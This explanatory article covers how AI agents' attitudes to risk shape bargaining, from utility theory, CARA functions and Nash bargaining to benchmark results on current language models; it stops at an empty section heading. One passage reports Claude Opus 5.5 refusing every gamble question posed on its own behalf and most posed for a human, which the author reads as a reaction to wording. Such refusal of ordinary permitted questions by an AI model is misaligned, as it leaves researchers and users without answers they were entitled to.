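# How an AI agent's attitude to risk shapes its dealings with bolder agents

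## What a risk attitude is, and what makes one agent bolder than another

A risk attitude is how an agent ranks a gamble over resources against a sure amount. Resources are money, computing power and other things useful for many goals. Economists developed the idea to describe people and firms, and it now applies to software too, because companies let AI agents bargain for them. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. These agents run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT.

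Suppose two companies each send a purchasing agent to the same supplier. The agents have the same information, skill and orders. The supplier's standing offer would save either company $40. Either agent could reject it and demand terms worth $100, but the supplier is equally likely to accept or walk away. If it walks away, the company saves nothing, so the demand is worth $50 on average. One agent takes the $40 and the other makes the demand, and they differ only in whether they will give up $10 of expected gain for certainty.

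### Utility functions and certainty equivalents

A utility function describes an agent's choices between gambles by giving each amount of resources a number, its utility, so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good. For an agent that starts with nothing and has the utility function √x, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so the certainty equivalent is $25, and the agent would take a sure $26 over the gamble.

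An agent is risk-averse if it values a gamble at less than its expected amount, risk-neutral if it values it at exactly that amount, and risk-seeking if it values it at more. Four functions cover the range:

| Utility function | Risk attitude | Expected utility of half a chance of $100 | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | risk-neutral | 50 | $50.00 |
| √x | risk-averse | 5 | $25.00 |
| x² | risk-seeking | 5,000 | $70.71 |
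| 1 − e^(−0.01x) | risk-averse | 0.316 | $37.99 |

When offered $40, the two risk-averse agents settle and the other two hold out. Only the dollar column can be compared between agents, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes the utilities without changing any choice. The utilities represent only an agent's preferences between gambles, not how hard it will work for a dollar. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, makes this point in response to the worry that such AIs would work less hard as they got richer.

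The last function in the table has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), meaning risk aversion that does not change with wealth. Its general form is 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how risk-averse the agent is. Forethought treats CARA as the ideal and uses α = 0.01 as its running example.

A CARA agent's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices. Preferring a higher expected value of 1 − e^(−α(w+x)) means preferring a lower expected value of e^(−α(w+x)), which equals e^(−αw) × e^(−αx). Existing wealth therefore multiplies every option by the same positive factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the CARA agent receives $1,000 before it faces the gamble, its certainty equivalent is still $37.99. The same gift raises the √x agent's certainty equivalent from $25 to $49.40, making it almost risk-neutral. Any independent gamble the CARA agent has running elsewhere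 cancels in the same way as wealth. Its choices can therefore be predicted without knowing what it owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts the resources of its own copies as part of its wealth.

CARA behaves oddly when the stakes are large relative to 1/α. With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of a prize is worth less than $69.32 to the agent, however big the prize is. With α = 0.000001, the agent is close to risk-neutral over sums like $1,000, so it finds a sure $1,000 about as good as a 50% chance of $2,001. It becomes very cautious only when millions are at stake. A useful description of an agent's risk aversion therefore has to specify the amounts involved.

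### Risk aversion without diminishing utility

In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes from the shape of the utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Some philosophers and economists doubt that this fully explains risk aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but puts great weight on getting at least one. Expected utility theory has to give both drinkers the same kind of utility curve.

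The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, for an expected-utility maximiser, mild caution over small bets can imply absurd caution over large ones. If such an agent turns down an even-odds bet of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down an even-odds bet of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

Rank-dependent theories, which John Quiggin put forward in 1982 and Lara Buchak later generalised, instead represent caution in how the agent weights probabilities. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and weights each improvement by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. With two outcomes, the value of a gamble is the utility of the worse one plus r(p) times the difference in utility, where p is the chance of the better one. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of a choice between a risky start-up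 and a dull, stable job. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and the job has 4, so an expected-utility maximiser joins the start-up. An agent with r(p) = p² values the start-up at only 3.10 and takes the job.

If that second kind of agent has a utility of x, it values a half chance of $100 at ½² × $100 = $25, the same as the √x agent. When both start with nothing, they agree on every gamble that offers a chance p of a prize and otherwise nothing, because both value it at p² times the prize. If each already has $1,000, the √x agent values the half chance of $100 at $49.40, while the rank-dependent agent still values it at $25. An experimenter who offers only win-or-nothing gambles to agents that start with nothing therefore can't tell the two apart.

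This flexibility leads rank-dependent agents to violate the independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same extra outcome into two gambles not reverse the preference between them. The standard worry is that these agents will make plans they later refuse to carry out. Buchak argues that neither problem shows them to be irrational. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so it avoids both problems. Forethought counts this in CARA's favour because a sophisticated AI would have less reason to argue itself out of the attitude.

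### When one agent is more risk-averse than another

A lower certainty equivalent on one gamble is weak evidence of an agent's general attitude to risk. The standard comparison goes back to Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964). It uses the coefficient −u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how fast the slope of the utility function falls at x, relative to the slope itself. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary scale of the utility numbers. The coefficient is 0 for the risk-neutral function, 1/(2x) for √x, −1/x for x², and α for CARA.

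For small gambles, the amount of money an agent gives up for certainty is roughly half the coefficient times the variance of the gamble. The approximation is close even for the $100 gamble, which is not especially small. That gamble has a variance of 2,500, so the formula gives $12.50 for the CARA agent, and the exact figure is $12.01.

The theorem built on this measure makes "more risk-averse" precise. As Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, sets it out, the following are equivalent for agents A and B:

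- A's coefficient is at least as high as B's at every amount of resources.
- A's utility function is a concave transformation of B's, that is, B's function with extra diminishing returns on top.
- A's certainty equivalent is no higher than B's for every gamble.

For risk-averse agents, another equivalent condition is that when A and B each divide the same sum between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher average return, A never puts more into the risky asset than B does.

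In many pairs of agents, neither is bolder than the other on every gamble. One such pair is the √x agent and the CARA agent with α = 0.01. Their coefficients of risk aversion are equal at a wealth of $50, and the √x agent is the more risk-averse below that level and the less risk-averse above it. If both start with nothing, the √x agent values a 50% chance of $100 at $25, and the CARA agent values it at $37.99. If both start with $100, the √x agent values the same gamble at $45.71, while the CARA agent's value is still $37.99.

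The bolder of two agents is therefore the one that is less risk-averse over the stakes in question, and the other is the more cautious. The bolder agent may still be risk-averse, as the CARA agent is over the first $100, where it is bolder than the √x agent.

### What looks like boldness from outside

An observer who sees only that the purchasing agent demanded $100 can't conclude that the agent is bold, because at least four other things produce the same behaviour.

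**Optimistic beliefs.** At even odds the √x agent takes the $40. If it thinks the supplier will agree with probability 0.7, the demand is worth $49 to it and it holds out, though its risk attitude hasn't changed. An agent can be both optimistic and cautious. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that current language models overestimate which tasks they can do but are also risk-averse, so a modest drop in overconfidence led to a large drop in risky decisions. One way to separate beliefs from risk attitude is to ask for the belief first. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), each model reports how risky it judges a situation to be and then decides what to do, and the experimenters infer its attitude from how the decision relates to the report.

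**A better fallback can make an agent act more boldly.** If a second supplier would save the √x agent a little over $7 should the talks fail, the agent will reject the $40 and hold out. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of AI negotiators, builds this kind of difference into its prompts. The strong buyer of a house has several similar houses to choose from and is under no pressure to buy, while the weak seller wants to liquidate in a recession. The buyer can hold out even if it dislikes gambles as much as the seller does.

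**Greater skill.** In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. For the same item, agents running on the stronger model, Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than agents running on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus. These prices don't show that Opus is bolder, because better terms can come from a better argument or a better-judged opening price, and the experiment didn't measure how either model ranks a gamble.

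**An instruction to be tough.** Some of the same employees told their agents to negotiate hard. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. This was one friendly market among colleagues, so it doesn't show that instructions never matter. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models and found that the patience written into the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. But patience is a willingness to wait for money, and a very patient agent can also be very risk-averse.

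All four can change what an agent gets without changing how it ranks gambles, so an experiment on risk attitudes has to hold them fixed or at least measure them.

### Whose resources are at risk

An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it bargains. In the purchasing case, the $40 and the $100 belong to the company, whose attitude to risk may differ from the agent's. A company that makes a thousand such purchases, each with independent odds, can expect about $50,000 if its agent always holds out and exactly $40,000 if it always settles. The company would presumably want a risk-neutral agent, since one that treats each purchase as the only one would cost it around $10,000.

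An agent that is cautious with its own resources need not be cautious with its employer's. Forethought compares AIs to hedge-fund traders, who are mostly risk-averse about their own wealth but whose employers design pay so that they trade the fund's money closer to risk-neutrally. A pay scheme can do the same for the √x agent if the agent keeps what it earns and starts with nothing. Suppose the company pays it 16 cents for saving $40 and $1 for saving $100, so that pay rises with the square of the saving. Settling then has a utility of √0.16 = 0.4, and holding out has an expected utility of ½ × √1 = 0.5. The agent holds out, as a risk-neutral company would wish, though it is as risk-averse about its own money as before. A counterpart sees only the behaviour that the agent and the pay scheme produce together.

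### Payoffs, equilibria and the disagreement point

So far the supplier's behavior has been random, like a coin toss. A real counterpart makes choices that depend on what it expects the agent to do, so the problem becomes one of game theory.

A payoff is what an agent gets from a given combination of everyone's choices. It can be measured in resources or in utility, and the agent's risk attitude determines how resources convert into utility. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they make no deal. In the purchasing case, it was zero for the company until the second supplier appeared. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

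Equilibrium is more a benchmark for real agents than a prediction of how they will behave. In the bargaining game that Liang and Xu used, equilibrium play reaches a deal in 1.25 rounds on average, while the language models took 2.98. In 19.2% of negotiations, the least capable models also accepted contracts that left one party with a loss.

Games often have many equilibria. Suppose two agents each write down how much of $100 they want. If the demands add up to $100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, and so are 80 and 20, because either agent would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. As long as each agent knows the other's demand, their risk attitudes make no difference.

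Risk attitudes matter once the demands are uncertain. Suppose each agent thinks the other is equally likely to ask for $10 or $60. It can ask for $40 and be sure of getting it, or ask for $90 with an even chance of getting nothing. A risk-neutral agent asks for $90, which is worth $45 on average, and the √x agent asks for $40. If these two meet, their demands total $130, which exceeds the $100 available, and neither gets anything. Had the risk-neutral agent known whom it was facing, it would have asked for $60 and got it. When a cautious agent deals with a bolder one, does its caution hurt it, protect it, or change the outcome for both?

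## How risk-averse current language models are

Risk attitudes can shape a deal between two AI agents only if the models behind them differ in how much they will give up for certainty. Researchers test for this difference by giving language models the same kinds of gambles that economists give human subjects.

### Measuring a model's certainty equivalent

Experimenters usually measure a model's attitude to risk with a price list, a series of choices between the same gamble and different sure amounts. A model that prefers the gamble to a sure $30 but not to a sure $40 has a certainty equivalent between $30 and $40.

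The most detailed recent measurements are in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, published in November 2026 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested nine current models from eight developers. In their base item, the model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. They made each of the eleven offers 50 times, because a model's answers can vary between runs, and then fitted a smooth curve to the share of sure choices at each amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

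Suppose a model always gambles when the sure amount is 7 tokens or less, chooses each option half the time at 8, and always takes the sure amount at 9 or more. Its certainty equivalent is 8 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 on average, so the model's risk premium is the 2 tokens it gives up for certainty. The √x agent would have a certainty equivalent of 5 and a risk premium of 5.

Premiums are hard to compare across gambles with different spreads. An agent facing an even chance of $85 or $115 can't sensibly pay more than $15 to avoid it, however cautious it is, while an agent facing $0 or $200 could pay up to $100. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore record where the certainty equivalent (CE) lies between the gamble's worst and best outcomes:

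u = (CE − worst) / (best − worst)

At even odds, a risk-neutral agent has u = 0.5, and a risk-averse agent has a lower u. The model in the example has u = 8/20 = 0.4.

### The trend towards risk neutrality

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the base item to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations to see how risk attitudes have changed over time. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A CARA agent would need an α of about 0.05 per token to match GPT-4.1 and about 0.014 to match GPT-5.1. The certainty equivalent changed less steadily among the smaller models, and GPT-5.4 nano's was only 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of the value the researchers count as neutral.

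Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-5.6's score of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, even though the gamble is worth 10. The score is below 10 because the sure offers are one token apart. GPT-5.6 gambles against a sure 9 and takes a sure 10, so the fitted curve crosses 50% about halfway between them. A risk-neutral agent values a sure 10 and the gamble equally, so it scores about 9.5 if it always takes the sure amount in a tie and about 10.5 if it always gambles. Models do seem to lean towards the sure amount. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 gambled in 99% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value, 3% when it had the lower, and 28% when the two were equal. A score of 9.49 is therefore compatible with neutrality, as is GPT-4.1 mini's 10.02, which they call risk-seeking.

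The score is also compatible with mild risk aversion. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 has a certainty equivalent of 9.50 on this item and would give the same answers as GPT-5.6. The two differ on larger gambles. For an even chance of $400 or nothing, the CARA agent's certainty equivalent is $67.50, while GPT-5.6's works out at about $190.

The researchers attribute the trend to newer models calculating the expected value and acting on it. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could reason before answering or saw all eleven offers at once, both of which make the calculation easier. But poor arithmetic doesn't explain the older models' caution. The team compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on a wider set of scenarios, and examined the answers that went against expected value. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of those answers,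 and outside the GLM family miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of them. The older models more often chose based on the story in the prompt, despite the numbers. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These figures depend on the models' written reasoning, which may not be what produced their choices.

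*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found risk aversion rather than neutrality in all twelve models it tested, to a degree that varied by developer. The models chose between assets described by expected return and standard deviation, for example 5% with a deviation of 10% against 12% with a deviation of 20%. They had to answer with a single unit of text, so they couldn't reason in writing first. If neutrality comes from calculation, its absence here isn't surprising. The subject may matter too, since some of the most neutral models in the Rethink Priorities tests also turn cautious about investments.

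### The Claude Opus exceptions

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend among leading models. It is more risk-averse than the others on average, and its attitude to risk depends more on the situation.

Opus 5 is less stable than its rivals in Mikaelson and colleagues' results, although they call it "substantially more stable". They measure stability by the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, so a higher value means a less stable model. Opus 5 scores 0.312 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all score below 0.04. Showing the offers one at a time instead of together shifts Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, and swapping the order of the two options shifts it by 0.95. Neither change affects GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini. A single certainty equivalent therefore describes Opus 5 less well than it describes the others.

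Claude Opus 5.5 has no usable score because it refused so many questions. It refused every question in which it was deciding for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use, and 69% of those in which it was deciding for a human. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions. The researchers describe Opus 5.5's refusals as more extreme risk aversion, but refusing to answer isn't the same as choosing the sure amount. On a question about how much autonomy an AI should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. That looks like a reaction to wording, as the researchers suggest elsewhere in the paper.

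### Does alignment training make models cautious?

Earlier work suggested that training models to behave ethically makes them more risk-averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models from 2023 how much of $10 they would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. Average answers ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. The researchers then further trained (fine-tuned) a version of the open model Mistral 7B on a small set of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Its average investment fell from $6.98 to $1.82, and it described itself as risk-averse about 98% of the time. Even when told to be risk-loving, the tuned model invested less than the original.

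The size of this effect is hard to interpret, because the asset has an expected gain of zero. A risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility should invest nothing in it, and a risk-neutral one should be indifferent between all amounts. The fall from $6.98 to $1.82 shows a shift towards caution, but neither number measures how risk-averse the model is. The version tuned only to be harmless invested $5 every time, which looks more like a habit of picking the middle than an attitude to risk. A more realistic test also showed a shift towards caution. Given figures from past recessions, the original model put 43% of a portfolio into shares rather than government bonds, and the fully tuned one put in 4%.

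Later results are more mixed. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave small open models a standard investor questionnaire, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks. The instruction-tuned versions scored lower than the untuned ones (25.6 against 27.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22.7 against 26.9 for Qwen2.5-7B), but all four scores fall in the questionnaire's "average" band. By late 2026 GPT-5.6 was close to risk-neutral on bare gambles, so training a model to be a safe assistant doesn't always make it cautious about money. Nobody has shown which part of Anthropic's training, if any, explains why Opus 5 differs.

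### Stakes, beneficiaries and realistic settings

A model that is nearly risk-neutral over 20 tokens isn't necessarily so over large sums. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models even chances of receiving half or one and a half times a gamble's expected value, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's risk premium rose from zero to about 8% of the expected value. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%, so Sonnet would swap an even chance of $5 million or $15 million for a sure $7.6 million. The √x agent, starting with nothing, would give up 6.7% of the expected value at every scale. Two smaller open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout.

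Some models' caution depends on who benefits. The researchers told each model that it was choosing for itself, for another AI or for a human, and in one further condition that each of the human's tokens would convert to $10. When the tokens had no stated use, five of the nine models chose differently depending on the beneficiary, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI. Giving the tokens a use usually made models more cautious. When Opus 5 chose for itself, its certainty equivalent fell by about half a token if tokens bought it computing hardware, and by about one token if they determined how strongly developers would steer it towards helpful behaviour.

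The table gives the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of each prize. The last two columns show the published figures converted into dollars. A risk-neutral agent would value the gambles at 10 tokens, $100 and $200.

| Model | 20 tokens, for itself | 20 tokens, for another AI | 20 tokens, for a human | $200, for a human | $400, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | $95 | $190 |
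| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 | $84 | $190 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.50 | 9.46 | $91 | $185 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 | $92 | $172 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 | $79 | $165 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 | $82 | $137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 | $96 | $123 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 | $84 | $65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.58 | 9.50 | $94 | not measurable |

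The small differences mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.50, for example, has a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, because its answers show only that it switches somewhere between 9 and 10. The larger differences don't rank the models consistently. Llama is the boldest model when it plays for its own tokens but the second most cautious when it faces a bare gamble for $400. That caution also fits poorly with its near-neutrality in the stakes experiment, though the prompt there printed the gamble's expected value, which may have helped Llama answer more neutrally.

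Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote thirteen realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most scenarios, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini became strongly risk-averse when they managed a pension fund for teachers. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen. When reasoning about the pension fund, it applied ordinary risk aversion on the teachers' behalf, arguing that a shortfall would hurt them more than a surplus would help them.

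Opus 5's largest departure came in a scenario about its own autonomy. One governance framework would let it make a fixed number of decisions in every 100 without human review, and the other would give it an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 instead of the gamble, which averages 45. It wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. An agent that doesn't want more autonomy will turn down this gamble whatever its attitude to risk, yet the method records the choice as extreme risk aversion.

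### What the answers don't show

The autonomy case is an example of a general limit. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate caution from a lack of use for more, because they didn't measure how much the models value each extra token, dollar or decision. Risk-neutral answers are easier to interpret, because a model that maximises the expected number of tokens probably values each token equally.

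All the gambles in the benchmark have even odds. A model could be risk-neutral at 50% and still give up a lot to avoid a 1% chance of disaster, or take long shots that a risk-neutral agent would refuse. In bargaining, the chance that talks fail is rarely one half, so testing only even odds limits how well the benchmark can predict how a model will negotiate. Wang and colleagues varied the odds and fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices. The best function for each model predicted between 60% and 94% of new choices. The lowest figure was for a reasoning model, which a single degree of risk aversion would describe badly.

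The most serious limit is that nobody has shown that a model's answers about lotteries predict what it does as an agent. There is some evidence that attitudes carry over between tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, some models kept a consistent attitude to risk when steering a drone through wind and obstacles and when managing investments, but both tasks were simulations.

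An agent's situation can also change its behaviour without changing its attitude to risk. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that maximise expected reward, and so would test as risk-neutral on a price list, but must stop when their budget reaches zero. Suppose such an agent has 10 points and one move left. A moderate action gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extreme action gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. The agent can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so its own averages are 8 and 9, and it picks the extreme action. With many moves left, it tends towards safer actions instead, because running out of points would end its chance to earn more.

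### Which pairs would differ, and how far a prompt can move them

If the answers do carry over, many pairs of current models would be almost equally bold over small sums. Two agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, or one on GPT-5.6 Sol and one on Sonnet 5, would rank nearly all such gambles alike when acting for a human. The gap is wider between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. In the purchasing case, the sure $40 was 80% of the risky demand's average value. At the same ratio, with a sure $80 against an even chance of $200 for a user, Opus 5 would narrowly settle and GPT-5.6 Sol would hold out. Kimi, GLM and Gemini would hold out too, but would settle if the sure sum were a few dollars higher. Pairs would also differ if one company still ran an older model, since GPT-4.1 would take 8 tokens over the base gamble and GPT-5.6 wouldn't. Kimi would also be bolder than a copy of itself if it believed it was playing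 for its own tokens and the copy was choosing for a person.

A prompt can create bigger differences than these, at least in small models. With a neutral prompt, the six models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 22.7 and 27.8 on the investor questionnaire. An aggressive prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 22.7 to 44.6, and a cautious one lowered it to 15.9. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B's scores stayed between 21.4 and 31.2. For an instruction-tuned model, a daring or cautious persona prompt may therefore matter more than the choice of model. But a questionnaire mostly records how a model describes itself, and the tuned Mistral model shows that training can limit an instruction's effect. In the Rethink Priorities tests, added sentences, such as a remark that a poker group would see the answer, barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's results. However, none of those sentences told it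 to be bold or cautious, and the reported range leaves out the fifth of variants with the most variable results.

Fine-tuning gives a principal finer control than prompting does. Wang and colleagues found that prompts changed the direction of a model's attitude to risk, but not by a predictable amount, while further training had more stable effects. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Forethought's proposal to make AIs risk-averse would depend on the same kind of control over much more capable models.

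## Dividing a surplus: why the more cautious bargainer usually gets less

A buyer who would pay up to $300 and a seller who would accept as little as $200 can create a surplus of $100 by trading, but they have to divide it. Any pair of demands that adds up to $100 is an equilibrium, so equilibrium alone doesn't settle the division. Bargaining theorists have built models that pick out one division, and in most of them the bolder agent gets the larger share.

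### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash proposed the best-known of these models in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' utility gains over the disagreement point. Take a risk-neutral agent with utility x and a cautious agent with utility √x. Both start with nothing, and both get nothing if they fail to agree on how to divide $100. If the cautious agent gets y, the product is

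(100 − y) × √y

The slope of this expression is zero when 100 − y = 2y, so the cautious agent gets $33.33 and the neutral agent gets $66.67. The product at this split is 384.9, compared with 353.6 for an even split.

The split is uneven because, at $50 each, the neutral agent would risk more than the cautious agent to get another dollar. It would accept about a 2% risk of breakdown, because the dollar adds 2% to what it already has. The same dollar adds only 1% to the cautious agent's utility, so the cautious agent would accept only about a 1% risk. At the Nash solution, both would accept the same risk for another dollar, about 1.5%.

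Maximising a product may look arbitrary, but Nash derived it from four conditions, which Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, set out:

- No other possible deal is better for both sides.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
- Rescaling either side's utility function makes no difference to the deal.
- Removing deals that the two sides would not have picked anyway makes no difference either.

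The example shows how these conditions lead to the product. If we divide the neutral agent's utility by 66.67 and the cautious agent's by 5.77, the $66.67–$33.33 deal is worth 1 to each, and no division of the $100 gives them a total above 2. In a larger problem where they could have any pair of utilities totaling 2 or less, the agents' positions would be identical, so the first two conditions would pick 1 for each. The $66.67–$33.33 deal remains the choice when we remove the imaginary deals and return to the original scales.

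A modest fallback can cancel the disadvantage of being cautious. If the cautious agent could get $12.50 elsewhere and the risk-neutral agent still had no alternative, the Nash solution would be an even split. A principal with a cautious agent may therefore find it easier to arrange a second supplier than to change the agent's attitude to risk.

### The general theorem

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that the example generalises. If a more risk-averse agent replaces one bargainer and nothing else changes, the Nash solution gives the opponent more. The theorem applies when both sides maximise expected utility, neither is risk-seeking, and the deal and the disagreement point are both sure amounts. Here, an agent is more risk-averse than another if it has a lower certainty equivalent for every gamble.

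The proof follows from the percentages above. A more risk-averse agent's utility function is a concave transformation of the original agent's, so each extra dollar raises the utility it has already gained by a smaller percentage. At the old split, the more risk-averse agent would accept less risk of breakdown for another dollar than its opponent would, so its share has to fall until both would accept the same risk.

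The result doesn't depend on Nash's fourth condition, the most disputed one. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with a requirement that an agent never lose when its possible gains improve. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the utility it would get from taking the whole surplus. For the √x agent and the neutral one, that means √(y/100) = 1 − y/100, which gives the cautious agent $38.20. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) explains that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the same theorem for this solution. If each agent's utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole surplus, a more risk-averse agent has a higher utility at every point in between, so it reaches any given fraction of its maximum with less money.

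Risk-seeking agents complicate matters because they may prefer gambling for the whole surplus to splitting it for sure. Suppose an agent with utility x² bargains with the neutral agent. If only sure divisions are possible, the Nash solution gives the risk-seeker $66.67 and the neutral agent $33.33. But both would rather toss a coin for the whole $100, because the toss is worth $70.71 to the risk-seeker and $50 to the neutral agent. If gambles are also allowed, the Nash solution is the coin toss. Volij and Winter point out that the same is true for any two risk-seekers, however risk-seeking each is. Against a neutral or risk-seeking opponent, an agent therefore doesn't improve its chances by becoming bolder than risk-neutral.

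It does make a difference against the √x agent. The Nash solution then gives the cautious agent $11.11 with probability ¾ and the whole $100 with probability ¼. The average is still $33.33, but the cautious agent values this gamble at only $25. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) showed that the theorem can reverse when a deal might leave one side worse off than no deal, because a cautious agent then needs better terms before it will sign.

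### Why a CARA agent's share collapses as the stakes grow

The √x agent gets a third of any surplus when it starts with nothing. A CARA agent's share depends on the size of the surplus. If it divides S dollars with a risk-neutral agent, the Nash solution maximises (S − y) × (1 − e^(−αy)). With α = 0.01 and t = 0.01y, setting the slope to zero gives

e^t + t = 1 + 0.01S

For S = 100, the right-hand side is 2, so t = 0.443 and the CARA agent gets $44.29. The table shows the results for larger sums.

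| Surplus | CARA agent gets (Nash) | Its share | CARA agent gets (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $44 | 44% | $44 |
| $1,000 | $218 | 22% | $175 |
| $10,000 | $457 | 4.6% | $339 |
| $100,000 | $690 | 0.7% | $525 |
| $1,000,000 | $921 | 0.09% | $723 |

Once the surplus is large, making it ten times larger adds only about $230 to what the CARA agent gets under the Nash solution. From a surplus of $1 million, it gets $921. Its utility can never exceed 1, and $921 already gives it 0.9999, so it has almost nothing to gain by holding out. It would accept at most a 1-in-10,000 risk of breakdown to get half of the million instead. The risk-neutral agent would accept a risk of about 50% to keep its $999,079 rather than settle for half. But if the CARA agent is bargaining for a company that values the 500,000th dollar about as much as the first, the company loses nearly $500,000 compared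 with an even split.

The percentage split depends only on α times the surplus. An agent with α = 0.00001 would get about $218,000 of the million, the same 22% that the first agent gets of $1,000. Whoever sets an agent's α therefore also sets how large a deal can be before the agent's share falls well below half.

Whether the cautious agent's share collapses also depends on the opponent. Two agents with the same α split any surplus evenly. If one has α = 0.01 and the other α = 0.001, the more cautious agent gets about $91,000 of a $1 million surplus. As the surplus grows, the shares of two CARA agents approach a fixed ratio, here one to ten, because extra money eventually adds almost nothing to the bolder agent's utility either. The cautious agent's share shrinks towards zero only against an opponent that keeps valuing extra money, such as the risk-neutral agent.

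Wealth can reduce the √x agent's bargaining disadvantage, but not a CARA agent's. If the √x agent already has $1,000, which it keeps whether or not the talks succeed, the Nash solution gives it $49.70 of the $100. The CARA agent gets $44.29 with or without the $1,000.

The differences between current language models would lead to much smaller gaps. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 valued a 50% chance of $200 for a human at about $79. That answer fits both a CARA utility function with α of about 0.0043 and the utility function x^0.75. If Opus 5 bargained over $200 with a risk-neutral agent, and its answers about lotteries carried over to bargaining, the Nash solution would give it $90 with the CARA function and $86 with x^0.75.

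### How fear of breakdown moves the split

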